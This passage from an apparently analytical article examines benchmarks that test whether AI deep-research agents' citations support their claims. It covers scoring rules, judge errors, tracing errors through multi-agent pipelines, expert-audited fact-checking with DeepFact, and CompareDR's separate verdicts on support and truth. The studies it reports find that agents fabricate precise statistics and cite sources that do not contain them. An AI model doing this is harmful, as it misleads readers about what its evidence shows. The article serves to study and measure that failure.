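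For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked, so a test for nonexistent pages, like the one from Rao and colleagues, would have passed nearly all of their citations. Among the 11 commercial models, however, between 39% and 77% of cited statements passed the third check, depending on the model. Opus 4.6 scored far below Opus 4.5, so newer models did not always do better. The three open models produced a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of questions.

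Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but every success rate in their results is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each model may have answered only 30. In that case, the 17% success rate for Pixtral Large, an open model, would mean five successful reports out of 30.

### What a score of 54% means

Several scoring rules can count a reasonable citation as a failure, so Opus 4.6's score may not mean that 46% of its citations were bad. It also does not mean that 46% of its facts were wrong.

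One rule concerns citations at the end of a passage, which the program also applies to the uncited sentences before them. Take this version of the reef example:

> The Great Barrier Reef lies off Queensland. UNESCO listed it in 1981. It has lost half its coral since 1995 [B].

The program links source B to all three sentences. B is only about the coral, so two of the three pairs fail. Onweller and colleagues chose this rule because language models often use one reference for several related sentences. But a model that cites a source only for the last sentence loses points for the others. In DeepResearch Bench, a language model identifies which sentences a citation covers, and it could list only the last one.

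The program also tests each citation separately against the whole sentence. A strict judge would therefore fail both citations in the corrected reef sentence, even though together they fully support it.

The third check also gives 0 whether the page contradicts the statement, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain. That score is right when the page lacks the information, but unfair when the program failed to extract a table or received only part of the page. For the relevance check, the program cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't mention a limit for the support check, but if the judge received the same shortened text, it would have rejected any statement whose support appeared only further down the page.

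The judge makes mistakes as well. Onweller and colleagues adjusted theirs after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. In the experiment by Leung and colleagues, models wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of sound citations. Suppose a judge rejects 30% of sound citations and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 75% of a report's citations are sound, its score will be

$$0.75\times0.70+0.25\times0.10=0.55$$

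So a report could score in the mid-fifties even if three-quarters of its citations are sound. The error rates in this example are only plausible guesses, and the true share of sound citations could also be close to the score.

The comparison between models is more trustworthy because all of them were scored by the same rules. It is hard to attribute a gap as large as the one between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini to the judge, although differences in where the models place their citations could explain part of it. A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence that cites it.

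*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the treatment of missing information can matter. The researchers, who work at JPMorganChase, had four agents from 2025 write investment reports on large American companies. They counted claims that were missing from the cited page separately from claims that nobody could check. A claim could be uncheckable because, for instance, the link was inaccessible or too general. The last column leaves out the uncheckable claims.

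| Agent | Supported | Not in the source | Could not check | Supported, of those checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 88% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% | 80% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% | 80% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% | 61% |

Perplexity leads Gemini by six points if an uncheckable claim counts as a failure, and they tie if it doesn't. Either choice is defensible. A reader can't use a citation that won't open, but that isn't evidence that the agent made something up. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, where they classify dead and blocked pages as system errors and unsupported conclusions as research errors.

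### More searching and less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could call its tools, for example to run a search. The table shows the share of cited statements that passed the support check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
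| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links still worked and pages were still relevant at least 92% of the time at every setting. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has gathered many passages mixes up which fact came from which page.

That may be right, but what the agents wrote could also have changed with the number of calls. An agent with two calls can write little more than a few plain facts from one or two pages. With 150 calls, it can attempt comparisons and conclusions, which are harder for any single page to support and so score worse when each citation is checked on its own. A fairer test would give agents the same outline to fill in, regardless of the number of calls.

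The samples may also be small. Onweller and colleagues don't report sample sizes for this experiment, but Opus 4.6's three scores at 50 calls are exactly what 49 citations would produce. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 points. Both models score lower with many calls than with two. The sudden drop for GPT-5.4 at 150 calls needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Finding the agent that made the mistake

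Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A planner may write the outline, searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes or assembles the final report. A fact or its citation can get lost at any of these steps.

In August 2026, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open systems: AI-Q from Nvidia, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They compared each agent's text only with the material that agent had received. Suppose a researcher's notes give the reef's listing as 1981, with a citation to source A. The orchestrator could then go wrong in four ways:

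- Hallucination: it writes 1983, which nothing in the notes supports.
- Reliance on uncited input: the notes gave the date without a citation, and it used the date anyway.
- Uncited output: it copies the date correctly but drops the citation.
- Insufficient citations: it combines the date with the coral loss and cites only source B.

To find where an error began, the program starts with a badly supported sentence in the final report and checks whether the agent that wrote it made a mistake. If so, the search ends. Otherwise, the program repeats the check on the agent that supplied the information. The researchers used 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. The first four rows below show how often sampled sentences or extracts contained a mistake.

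| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher's extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Share of final errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

Agents that worked on one page at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's searcher wrote summaries that combined all the pages from a search, and 62% of the sampled sentences had an error.

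The orchestrators in AI-Q and MS-Agent had fairly low error rates but accounted for most of the errors in the final reports. One reason is that much of what the other agents write never appears in those reports. Another is the tracing rule, which works backwards from the final report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator.

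The systems differed even more in the kinds of errors they made than in where those errors originated. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small 20-billion-parameter model, which often fabricated a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. The other two systems use stronger models for the orchestrator, and most of the errors in their final reports were missing or incomplete citations for information the agent had. Two reports with equally poor recall can therefore differ greatly in how trustworthy they are.

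Hirsch and colleagues found that the program's verdicts matched human ones on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. They also tried two repairs on 50 tasks. Giving the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Adding one sentence to its prompt telling it not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Neither change significantly affected the score for report quality. The recall scores have standard errors of three to four points, so those gains could be partly due to chance, but both repairs take almost no effort to try.

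### Claims that no citation covers

Even a perfect citation checker would skip any claim without a citation. In a research report, these are often the conclusions, which the agent draws from several documents. The checker would also accept a false claim if an outdated or one-sided source supported it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, March 2026) therefore checks each claim against the wider scientific literature, whether or not the report cites a source for it.

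Their verifier, DeepFact-Eval, works like this:

1. It reads the whole report to find out what the claim means in context.
2. It writes several different search queries.
3. It retrieves documents and summarises them.
4. It asks each document follow-up questions about details that matter to the claim and that a summary might omit.
5. If the evidence is still too thin and the budget allows, it searches again. Otherwise it gives a verdict with reasons.

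Testing such a verifier requires a set of claims with known answers, and researchers normally get the answers from experts. Huang and colleagues first tested the experts. They recruited PhD-level specialists, each with at least one peer-reviewed paper on the subject as first author. The specialists judged claims from AI reports on questions they had proposed. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. About one in five of these was a narrow claim that its source clearly supported, and the rest contained an error the researchers had inserted, such as swapped cause and effect or a missing qualifier.

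Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%, so the experts must have missed at least about a quarter of the planted errors. This is a problem for any benchmark that treats one expert's label as the truth. Checking one claim in a technical report can take hours, and few people know enough about each subject to review the expert's work.

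Huang and colleagues propose a procedure called audit-then-score, which lets a system under test dispute the answer key:

1. Experts label the claims and record their reasons.
2. A verifier judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor, here the expert, compares the two sets of reasons and changes the label if the verifier's case is stronger.
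4. The researchers score the verifier against the updated labels.

The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9% over three audits with increasingly strong verifiers. In what appears to be the first audit, they switched in 80% of the cases where they had been wrong and the verifier was right, and kept their answer in 83% of the cases where they had been right and the verifier was wrong, so they did not simply defer to it. But the audit never produced the right answer on the 11% of test claims where both had been wrong. Part of the improvement may come from the experts seeing the same claims up to four times.

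The resulting benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, has 944 claims from 20 reports and took more than 400 hours of expert work. These are results on its 621 test claims, with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model unless the table names another:

| Verifier | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | Negligible |
| FIRE, which can repeat its search | 58.5% | Negligible |
| GPT Researcher, a research agent used as a verifier | 69.1% | $0.18 |
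| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | Not given |

SAFE, the older method that searches the web for each claim, recognised only 41% of the supported claims. It relies on short extracts from search results, while the evidence for a technical claim is often scattered through a paper. At $1.16 a claim, checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350, or about $63 if the claims were checked in groups of ten.

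DeepFact-Eval had an advantage in this comparison because two of the three verifiers that had challenged the labels were versions of it. Experts approved each change, but the labels may still be biased towards how DeepFact-Eval assesses evidence. Huang and colleagues recognise this risk and plan to have experts recheck the benchmark once updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts. DeepFact-Eval also did well on SciFact, a set of scientific claims it had not helped to label, matching 84.6% of the original labels.

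Apart from the sentences with planted errors, 27.0% of the test claims lacked support in the literature or conflicted with it. The researchers picked important and risky claims, so this is not the error rate for an average sentence.

### Separate verdicts on support and truth

A checker that searches beyond the cited page can run into a different problem. If it finds good evidence elsewhere, it may pass a claim whose own citation is useless. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, avoid this by asking for two verdicts. A model first judges the citation, using only the cited pages. It then judges whether the claim is true, using those pages and anything else it finds, and it may not go back and change the first verdict. With the reef's listing date, every combination is possible:

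| Sentence and citation | Does the cited page support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "UNESCO listed the reef in 1981", citing source A | Yes | Yes |
| The same sentence, citing the coral survey | No | Yes |
| "UNESCO listed the reef in 1983", citing a page that misprints the date | Yes | No |
| The same sentence, citing source A | No | No |

One Gemini report described how a machine called a spinning cone column removes alcohol from wine. It gave operating temperatures and included a claim that the machine recovers all the aroma. The cited study was about GoLo, a different technology that works under different conditions. The cited page existed and was on the right subject, so the first two PwC checks would probably have passed it.

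The benchmark, published in November 2026, covers 360 reports that nine systems wrote for the same 40 tasks, and it includes newer models than the other studies here. These are the scores for evidence, which cover both the quality of the sources and how well they support the claims:

| System | Evidence score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | 86.1 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 83.6 |
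| Kimi Researcher (Kimi K3) | 76.6 |
| Claude Research (Claude Opus 5) | 69.6 |
| MiniMax Agent (MiniMax M3) | 60.9 |
| GPT Researcher (GPT-5.5) | 59.1 |
| DuMate Deep Research | 50.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 46.1 |
| Qwen Deep Research (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 39.6 |

The score of 86.1 combines ratings of each report with comparisons against the other systems' reports, and the judge sends only selected claims for checking, so it is not the percentage of citations that hold up. It can help someone choose among these nine systems, but it doesn't estimate how many citations in a new report will fail. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, which makes LongCat. In a smaller comparison of seven systems, a different set of LongCat reports scored 66.4 for evidence, while ChatGPT scored 85.7.

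Evidence was also the quality on which the automatic judge and the human reviewer agreed least. They chose the same report, or both called a tie, in 59% of 80 comparisons, compared with 86% for overall quality. All the human preferences came from one person, and the DeepFact experiment gives reason to doubt that the judge was wrong in every disagreement. Overall agreement was 69 out of 80 with or without source checking. When Wu and colleagues audited the checks, they found confused publication years in some and, in others, scores lowered because a page would not open.
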